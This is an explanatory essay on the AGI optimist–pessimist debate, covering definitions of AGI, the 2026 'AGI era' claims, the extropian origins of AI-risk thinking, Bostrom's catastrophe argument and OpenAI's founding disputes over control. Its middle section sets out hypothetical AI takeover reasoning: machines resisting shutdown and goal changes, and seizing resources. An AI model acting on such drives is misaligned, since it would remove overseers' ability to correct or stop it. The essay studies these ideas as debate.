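# Optimists and pessimists about artificial general intelligence: how the camps formed, what divides them, and whether their debate draws attention from power

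## What the two camps are, and what is meant by power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and since the 1990s the people who expect it have argued over whether it will bring abundance or catastrophe. Press accounts usually describe two camps. Optimists, also called boomers, accelerationists or e/acc (short for "effective accelerationism"), expect advanced AI to be greatly beneficial and oppose slowing it. Pessimists, whom their opponents call doomers, think advanced AI could well cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Other critics object to the debate itself because, they argue, it draws attention away from the companies and people who already hold power over AI.

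### The vocabulary

Pessimists worry mostly about superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people in nearly every field. They fear it poses an existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that researchers who study discrimination and surveillance also use "existential" for threats to the existence of a particular person or community. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This definition leaves open what the system should do when developers and users want different things, or when what people ask for isn't good for them.

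A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other named capability, will arrive. Some forecasters ask when machines will do most professions as well as a typical person, while others ask when AI will have a measurable effect on the whole economy, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The choice of capability can move the date by decades, even when the descriptions sound almost alike. In the expert survey results that Aguilera Briones (2026) cites in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, but the full automation of labour doesn't reach even odds until 2116.

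A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand in the rationalist community, an online circle interested in reasoning and AI risk, and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. People's figures often aren't comparable, because only some assume that somebody builds superintelligence and the period covered ranges from a decade to a century. The same person may also give more than one figure. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a probability of about 50% in 2023 that humanity would damage its future beyond repair within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% that AI would take over. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, gave more than 50% as his own impression and 10 to 20% all things considered.

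### One model, several verdicts

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." At the briefing he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus also asked whether Huang, whose company's chips were used to train Astra, had a financial incentive to make the claim.

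The quarrel was only partly about what Astra could do. The parties were also using different definitions, or none.

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires comparing the model with paid workers across the economy. OpenAI has a test that comes close, GDPval, which uses tasks from 44 occupations. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch. It also acknowledges that even a high score would prove little, because the tasks are one-off and most jobs last for months. OpenAI did publish Astra's score on a test of multi-step business workflows, which was 41.4%. The claim is therefore unproven by the Charter's definition.

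ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI differently, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize, a non-profit, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and counts the moves it needs. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it saved. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Although that is about as strong a result as the test allows, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. The test covers only closed games with fixed rules, while the definition covers any skill a human can acquire.

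*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a theory of human cognition from psychometrics to divide intelligence into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what one has learned, and a model with that gap can't score above 90%. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors, and Forrester complains that he has since moved to a harder list of ten requirements, several of them closer to superintelligence.

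Other tests for AGI are much looser. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Fortune noted at the time that few researchers accept this as a definition.

Aguilera Briones has tried to treat the problem systematically. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychometrics or the efficiency of learning. He could not reach a verdict under the economic definitions because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. He selected the definitions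 and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more an illustration than a finding. But he seems right in his main point that the definitions measure different things and that better models alone will not make them agree.

The choice of definition has had financial consequences. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would have ended once it reached AGI. The companies removed that condition in April 2026, a little over four months before Brockman's welcome. Aguilera Briones regards the authority to set the definition as itself a form of power, because declaring that AGI has arrived can change valuations and trigger or delay regulation.

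### How much change, and whether it is good

The two-camp picture merges a question about scale (how much will AI change the world?) with a question about value (will the change be good?). In *What the AI debate is really about*, the political commentator Matthew Yglesias (2024) argues for separating them. He says most people who oppose the doomers do not expect superintelligence, so they are not hopeful about it either. They see AI as roughly like smartphones or cryptocurrency, and they happen to like new technology. This is his impression from reading and conversation, not a count, but it describes a position that the usual labels miss.

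| | The change will be mostly good | The change will be mostly bad |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon change society far more than earlier general technologies did | Optimists | Pessimists |
| AI will change society about as much as earlier general technologies, or less | Sceptics of transformation who like the technology, including many people whom others call optimists | Sceptics of transformation who dislike it, and many present-harms critics |

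Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wrote the 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, is a clear optimist. He wants governments to let companies build AI as fast as they can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and puts his p(doom) above 95%, is a clear pessimist. He wants an international agreement to halt the development of more capable systems.

Present-harms critics hold that the main problems are what AI companies do now, such as surveillance, exploiting workers and gathering power. One of them, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, wants regulators to make the companies open about their data and systems and accountable for the results. Critics like her usually reject the industry's forecasts as hype, which is why they sit in the lower row, but their case would hold even if the forecasts were right. A police force can misuse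 face recognition whether or not AGI arrives. Sceptics of transformation doubt the forecasts themselves. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who with Sayash Kapoor describes AI as a "normal technology", wants governments to make institutions more resilient to accidents and misuse, and opposes restricting who may develop AI.

Two people can therefore disagree about AI policy without disagreeing about values. An optimistic investor who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet might be as frightened as Yudkowsky if he came to expect superintelligence, and Yudkowsky would have much less to fear if he stopped expecting it. Other disputes are between people in the upper row. On the day Huang announced that AGI had arrived, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000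 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Both men evidently considered Astra a very large step.

The grid oversimplifies in one respect, because people can expect great benefits and still see a serious chance of disaster. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but he continued building AI.

"Doomer" fits such people poorly. Mostly opponents use the word, although a few pessimists have adopted it, such as Liron Shapira, who hosts an interview programme called *Doom Debates*. Yglesias observes that those who raise safety concerns say careless development could doom humanity, and that few of them, outside a handful of internet personalities, say humanity is doomed. He adds that nobody calls a supporter of utility regulation an "electricity doomer", though an unregulated power industry would kill people.

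### Disagreement on one question, agreement on another

Bristow and colleagues examine a different pair of camps, Ethics and Alignment, which correspond roughly to present-harms critics and pessimists. In the stereotype, Ethics cares about harms that are already happening, traces them to society, and rejects recent claims about AI as hype. It thinks developers can steer the technology and should answer for it. Alignment believes the claims and worries about a future catastrophe, which it traces to the technical problem of specifying goals. It sees developers as partly captive to geopolitics and competition. It also draws on effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with available resources, and on longtermism, which gives people in the far future the same moral weight as people today, both of which Ethics rejects.

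The paper argues that some of these contrasts are misleading. Discrimination is labelled "near-term" but will be around for a long time, while a loss of control, labelled "long-term", could do serious harm within a decade. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased policing system endangers nobody.

They do think some differences are real. Alignment researchers generally believe that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous agents that people cannot control, while Ethics researchers think this is impossible, or extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two groups therefore also disagree about matters such as how urgent the problem is and who deserves funding. They weigh interests differently too. Alignment researchers tend to consider the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas Ethics researchers give priority to those who already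 carry the heaviest burdens.

Yet both groups think technology companies usually fail to take ethics and responsibility seriously. Both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policy proposals. Someone who sees no chance of rogue AI could endorse the same bill as someone who puts the chance at 50%. Agreement can also be less comfortable, as when a pessimist and an accelerationist both believe that recent models are a step change, or a present-harms critic shares an investor's doubts about superintelligence.

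Bristow and colleagues list further disputes that cut across the camps: whether to release powerful models openly, whether "intelligence" is a quantity at all, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether those companies benefit when people talk about extinction. People who agree about extinction can disagree about corporate power. The essay collects positions but does not count how many people hold each combination. They also withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check all of it.

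### Five kinds of power

Concentration of power means that few people or organisations control markets, infrastructure, political decisions, force or information. The five can go together, but they work differently:

- Market power is the ability to set prices and terms because customers have few alternatives. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token (the fragment of text by which AI companies charge) as its predecessor, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Whether that shows market power depends on how easily customers can move to a rival.
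- Infrastructure power is control over what others need in order to build AI at all, such as chips, data centres and electricity. Huang's announcement of AGI came with a promise of 400,000 more processors.
- Political power is influence over laws and officials, through lobbying, donations or expert advice.
- Military power is the capacity to use or threaten force, cyberattacks included. OpenAI says that Astra can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains. The company restricts the most dangerous of these abilities to a small group of vetted users, and it does the vetting.
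- Informational power is control over what people see, what others know about them and what outsiders can verify. A company that chooses which of its test results to publish has some of it.

A measure that limits one kind of power can increase another. If a government allowed only a few licensed firms to train powerful models, fewer people could misuse them, but the licensed firms would face less competition. Critics of safety rules call this regulatory capture, meaning that the rules end up serving the firms they should restrain.

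Optimists also speak about concentrated power. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In a later set of principles, it promises to resist the technology's potential to put power "in the hands of the few", and in another statement it says those few could be companies, governments or individuals. The Charter does not define "unduly", and OpenAI's own power is in dispute. Pessimists also worry that power will pass from all people and institutions to AI systems.

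### Whose attention

The distraction claim is that talk of AGI, and above all of extinction, reduces attention to present harms and present power. Bristow and colleagues report it as a charge about regulators, academics and funders, and they describe press coverage as another source of resentment. The audiences need separating, because attention is scarce in different ways for each:

- The public's attention shows up in polls. People can worry about two things at once, and alarm about one danger from AI might well increase alarm about others.
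- The press has limited space, so one can count stories about extinction against stories about labour or surveillance. A single story can also cover both.
- Lawmakers have a limited number of hearings and votes. Here the evidence would be in bills and amendments, including those that never came to a vote.
- Funders cannot spend the same money twice, though concern about AI can bring in donors who would otherwise have given nothing to the field.

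The claim could therefore be true of a foundation's grants but false of public opinion. Bristow and colleagues note that people on the two sides disagree about how far the resources are zero-sum.

They also explain why companies might welcome talk of extinction. Such talk makes their products seem powerful, which helps attract investors and recruits, and it can draw lawmakers' attention away from copyright and surveillance. Media companies gain from drama. These benefits give companies a motive, but it takes polls, media coverage, legislative records and grants to show whether any of the four audiences actually turned away from present harms.

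## The 1990s to 2014: one circle of enthusiasts divides over safety

Optimists and pessimists about AGI descend largely from the same small group of technology enthusiasts, who found one another on the internet in the 1990s. Many of them called themselves extropians and wanted technology to remove the limits on human life, including death. Contributors to their mailing list, which opened in 1991, included the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University. All three came to expect machines that surpass people, but they came to disagree about how it would happen and how dangerous it would be.

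Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the group its central image, the singularity. In *Technological Singularity* (1993) he predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He reasoned that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. He described this event as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He thought it might come through computers, networks, close links between brains and machines, or biological improvement of the brain, and that it could threaten humanity's existence.

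The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the hopeful version to a much larger audience. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power to predict a singularity in about 2045. Yudkowsky was working on a different kind of singularity, a machine clever enough to rewrite itself. He wrote that it had little to do with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute to build such a machine, with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins.

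### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *Sites*, a message to the extropian list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page that offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He was 17 and had come across the idea of self-improving machines that year. He decided at once to spend his life creating them, as he recalled in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of a series of autobiographical blog posts from 2008. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought the question showed a poor understanding of intelligence. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, so he was sure that a better thinker would have better ethics.

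By 1997 he had what he thought was a proof, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility makes no difference to any choice and we should act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so we need a superintelligence to find it for us. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity must believe either that extinction is the right outcome, or that no outcome is right, in which case there is no reason not to build it. He also had a more ordinary reason for haste, which was his fear that people would develop weapons based on nanotechnology before superintelligence arrived.

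According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, the flaw was that he had equated what is right with an argument that would compel any mind. Without such an argument, a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and still not act on it. His doubts began with the thought that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on the design features that would make an AI benevolent, but he still treated the subject as insurance in case his main theory was wrong.

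In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he explains that the argument that finally persuaded him came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. He had thought of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites, one blind and the other foresighted. The story added a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any thought. He saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of possible states, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. The word "goal" had misled him because it suggests someone who wants things and might notice that a goal is foolish or isn't what the programmers meant. He now pictured an AI as a model that links actions to outcomes, together with a utility function that scores those outcomes. With a different function, the same machinery would steer the world somewhere else, and greater intelligence would only make it better at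 getting there.

He then applied this to his own 1997 design. As far as he could tell, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use, and killed everyone in the process.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates this realisation to late 2002 and says he knew he had to stop. He had previously accepted the argument that careful developers mustn't delay because careless ones would overtake them. He came to think that beating rivals was no help if his own machine was lethal, and that the only safe rule for someone in his position was not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

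Yudkowsky wrote these recollections about six years later, in essays meant to teach a lesson about reasoning. He admits he isn't sure of the order of events, or even the year, and a reader who had followed his work at the time remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. But the 1996 message and the 2001 study confirm where he started and that his worries grew in stages.

He still wanted to build AI himself, safely, and the demand for a worldwide halt came later. As late as October 2013, he told Holden Karnofsky, who advised philanthropists, that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem and that the mission of his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) was to "just go do it", according to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*.

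### The argument for catastrophe

Yudkowsky's realisation supplied one part of a longer argument, which Bostrom set out most fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It has five steps:

1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
2. That machine will design a better one, which will design a better one still, until the result is far more capable than any human.
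3. A machine's intelligence does not determine its goals.
4. Whatever its final goal, a capable machine will usually have reason to protect itself and to gather resources.
5. Few of the goals it might have would leave room for people, so unless its designers take great care, the outcome will be a catastrophe.

The first step is a prediction about engineering, and no amount of reasoning can settle it.

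The second comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could also design better machines than people could. He called the resulting process an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The two camps have argued about that condition ever since.

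Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how the time between doublings changes. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined AIs that research their own improvement and double their speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... add up to four years, so on paper the AIs reach infinite speed in that time. More generally, suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. If r is less than 1, all the doublings finish within T/(1 − r), unless physical limits intervene. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is greater than 1, the growth rate gradually falls. The value of r cannot be deduced by logic alone. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence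 to improve itself.

The third step is a conceptual claim, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Many people outside the circle accept at least a weak form of it. When the economist Caplan (2016) answered a list of propositions from Yudkowsky, he readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to judge. Because the thesis concerns possible minds, it does not give the probability that a particular method of building AI will produce a bad goal, and in 2014 nobody had a system on which they could have measured that probability.

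The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied the fourth step in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will try to get more computers and avoid being switched off, because both help it calculate more digits. It will also resist changes to its goal, because a machine with a different goal would calculate fewer. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky's example, which Caplan quotes, is a machine that maximises the number of paperclips. It could use the atoms in people's bodies to make paperclips, even though it doesn't hate them.

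This step is also conceptual, but it applies only to machines that plan ahead to bring about some state of the world. Roko, a commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, questioned whether every mind works like that. His example was a program that switches the world between states A and B forever, so it can't be maximising the value of either. Another commenter replied that one could give the value 1 to a history in which A and B alternate and 0 to every other history. Roko answered that, by this standard, everything maximises something. He was right, and a description that fits every possible machine can't show that a particular machine will seize resources. Yudkowsky agreed that people don't maximise a utility function, but he stood by his insight. Which kind of machine engineers would build was an empirical question.

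The last step mixes the two kinds of claim. Karnofsky restated the institute's case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) and gave as its reason that the things people value are a tiny subset of what is possible. This may well be true, but engineers don't pick goals at random. How often they would get the goal wrong depends on their methods and on whether they could correct a mistake in time.

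Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had worked with the Singularity Institute, objected in 2010 to what he called its "Scary Idea". He accepted that AGI was a potential existential risk, but rejected the stronger claim that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very quickly and end humanity. He said he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, found no clear argument for this claim, and had to construct one himself. *Superintelligence* later set out the argument clearly but did not resolve the empirical doubts.

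### Hanson's reply

Hanson disputed the second step. He and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they debated it in late 2008. Hanson also expected machines to transform the economy, but he doubted that a single project could get far ahead of everyone else and do it alone.

In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson starts from the observation that tools help people make other tools. Sometimes a set of tools forms a cycle, in which A improves B, B improves C and C improves A, and the whole set gets better quickly. These bursts are common in the history of technology, but they usually end soon. He counted no more than three in human history that had lastingly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

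He then asks the reader to imagine a venture capitalist with a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another, and it plans to refine them in private until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. An investor would want extraordinary evidence before believing this, since ordinary companies depend on thousands of improvements made elsewhere. Hanson thought claims about a self-improving AI should meet the same standard.

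Yudkowsky replied that the comparison overlooked an AI's potential to improve the intelligence that did the inventing. Earlier bursts of invention, he argued, had all relied on the same human brain. He took the evolution of humans from earlier apes as a sign that modest changes to a brain can have enormous effects.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had measurements of AI improving AI. Hanson's view had more evidence behind it, because most bursts do fizzle out, but three cases are few to extrapolate from, and his count is relevant only if AI resembles earlier tools. Their disagreement was also about who would hold power. If improvements spread as Hanson expected, many companies and countries would share the gains. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first project to succeed would determine everyone's future, and he hoped to lead that project.

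In *What I Think, If Not Why* he rejected the description of this plan as "declaring total war on the rest of humanity". He personally hoped for a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules and then fade into the background, but he didn't think he was entitled to program that preference into it. This reply covers his intentions, but not who would check them or the machine once it was running.

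### New terms, and money for a laboratory

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper in which the physicist Mark Gubrud warned about the military uses of nanotechnology and other advanced technologies. The phrase attracted little notice. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, suggested it to Goertzel, who wanted a title for a book about machines with broad abilities rather than skill at one task. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, came out in 2007 with a chapter by Yudkowsky.

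The first known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky had started that year as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias. The commenter, a programmer called Tim Tyler, didn't much favor caution. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay about his own folly, Tyler remarked that races don't usually go to the most cautious, and he cited a 2008 survey's estimate of a 5% risk of such a catastrophe before 2100.

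Legg joined the discussion of the same essay in 2008 with a practical objection. He thought that someone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete AGI design would probably overlook important things, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Yudkowsky replied that safety was not a part one could add later, because "do the right thing" describes the whole machine. Legg wasn't persuaded. He argued that a small group that set itself a harder problem than its competitors was unlikely to finish first, so its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Another reader answered, "then we're all doomed." Much of the later argument between safety researchers and AI companies already appears in this exchange.

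Two years later Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build AGI. Some of their money came through the people who were most worried about AGI. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had become a major donor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel around the time of the institute's annual Singularity Summit in 2010, and Thiel's investment firm backed DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another donor to the institute, also backed the company.

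In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for $400 million. DeepMind required Google to set up an ethics board as a condition of the sale, according to *Superintelligence FAQ*. Elon Musk, another early investor in DeepMind, publicly recommended Bostrom's book the same year and helped found OpenAI in 2015.

### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement, think this shared history is central to understanding the whole debate. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (First Monday, 2024), they argue that seven overlapping ideologies form a single movement rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, (modern) cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve the human body and mind with technology, singularitarians work to bring about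 the singularity, and modern cosmists look forward to merging with machines and spreading through space.

On this account, accelerationists and doomers are two wings of one movement. Both treat AGI as the decisive event in history, and both use enormous hypothetical stakes to justify building it, whether to reach utopia or to make sure the right people build it first. Gebru has called the movement a secular religion that sells utopia and apocalypse. She and Torres prefer systems built for defined tasks, which engineers can test, to what they call "unscoped systems which are inherently unsafe".

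Part of their evidence is that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, presided over Britain's Eugenics Society a few years later. They also point to people who have belonged to more than one of the movements. Bostrom, for example, was a leading transhumanist before he became an influential writer on existential risk, and Yudkowsky has been an extropian, a singularitarian and a rationalist. Critics of the movement add that Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a 1996 message to the extropian mailing list in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

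Several writers object that the acronym groups together people who disagree. Ozy Brennan, in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, accuses Torres of misunderstanding the philosophies and taking thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who write from the left wing of transhumanism, call the thesis a conspiracy theory and say some of the seven outlooks are incompatible. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The philosopher Seth Lazar finds the account highly polemical and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether the account is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

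The early documents contain evidence both for and against the theory that the movement simply inherited the aims of the eugenicists. In his 1996 message, Yudkowsky announced a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence as well as his page on the singularity, and intelligence was plainly the human quality he cared about most. But according to *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he wanted everyone to have more of it. He says he was annoyed by the Nietzschean strain in science fiction and took care not to draw a line between a superior group and everyone else. This is his own later account, but it fits the theory poorly.

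Gebru and Torres are more convincing when they describe how the network operated. Yudkowsky helped Legg find an investor even though the two disagreed about safety. The eugenic ancestry is much less useful for judging the argument for catastrophe. Huxley's politics have no bearing on how quickly an AI could improve itself, and Hanson and Goertzel, who came from the same circle as Yudkowsky, were among the first to say that he was wrong about that speed.

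## 2015 to 2022: worried founders start laboratories, and critics of present harms organise

By early 2015 Google owned DeepMind, the best-funded company that openly aimed to build AGI. On 25 May Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit to hold the technology on behalf of the world.

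Both men were pessimists at the time, at least in what they wrote. Three months earlier, Altman had said on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By his own account, Musk had also argued about AI with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital forms of life. In a 2016 email, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and said the company was causing him extreme mental stress.

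These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's replies to it. Each side had reason to release the ones that helped its case. But the founders wrote them years before the dispute, and were unusually frank about who should control AGI.

### A laboratory for everyone, with five people in charge

In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman also suggested delaying a public letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied that he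 agreed with all of it.

OpenAI's founders repeatedly raised the danger of concentrated power while drafting their announcement. In his version of 8 December, Musk wrote that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated". Altman wrote in his that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Three days later, OpenAI (2015) published the announcement without either phrase. It called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills and for people to share it broadly and evenly. It cited deep learning's recent successes as background and said that human-level AI, whenever it came, would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest.

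In its press release, which Conn (2015) reproduced the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words from OpenAI's website, where the phrase now ends at "possible". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the company also dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

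The deleted word marked a real conflict between spreading AI widely and keeping it safe, though it is weak evidence about conduct. In December 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that if AI improves itself very quickly and a safe one is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help whoever is least careful. Someone sent Musk the post, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that the company should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once OpenAI had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup."

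### Who could become a dictator

Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in commitments because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google's spending, and he promised to cover any shortfall. OpenAI says the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024).

That was far too little for what Sutskever had in mind by 2017. Researchers had learned to link hundreds of processors and could run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. He told Musk that, to compete, a laboratory therefore needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors and he wanted 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000, and that someone could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion in hardware.

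In a timeline of the dispute, OpenAI (2024) says that everyone, including Musk, agreed that summer to create a for-profit company but could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted more than half the shares and the post of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He pictured a board of perhaps sixteen people, of whom he would appoint four, "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

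On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They said they had nearly accepted Musk's terms because they had not seriously considered what would happen if OpenAI succeeded. They wrote that the proposed structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiations had shown them how much control mattered to him. They said OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company through which Musk could do the same.

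They had doubts about Altman too. They didn't understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had led them to neglect the question of control.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. In January 2018 he told them OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he pressed for a merger with his car company, Tesla. Brockman replied that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they should try their best to remain a non-profit. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. Musk left the following month to pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

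### The Charter and the investors

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which tried to address both races to build AGI and concentrated power. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious. It explained that it had to compete at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

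OpenAI needed investors to stay at the cutting edge. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" partnership, which the non-profit would control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. TechCrunch calculated that the cap would not affect an investor who put in $10 million until the stake had returned $1 billion. Only a minority of board members could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The arrangement would let OpenAI raise capital and offer employees what its announcement, quoted by Vice, called "startup-like equity".

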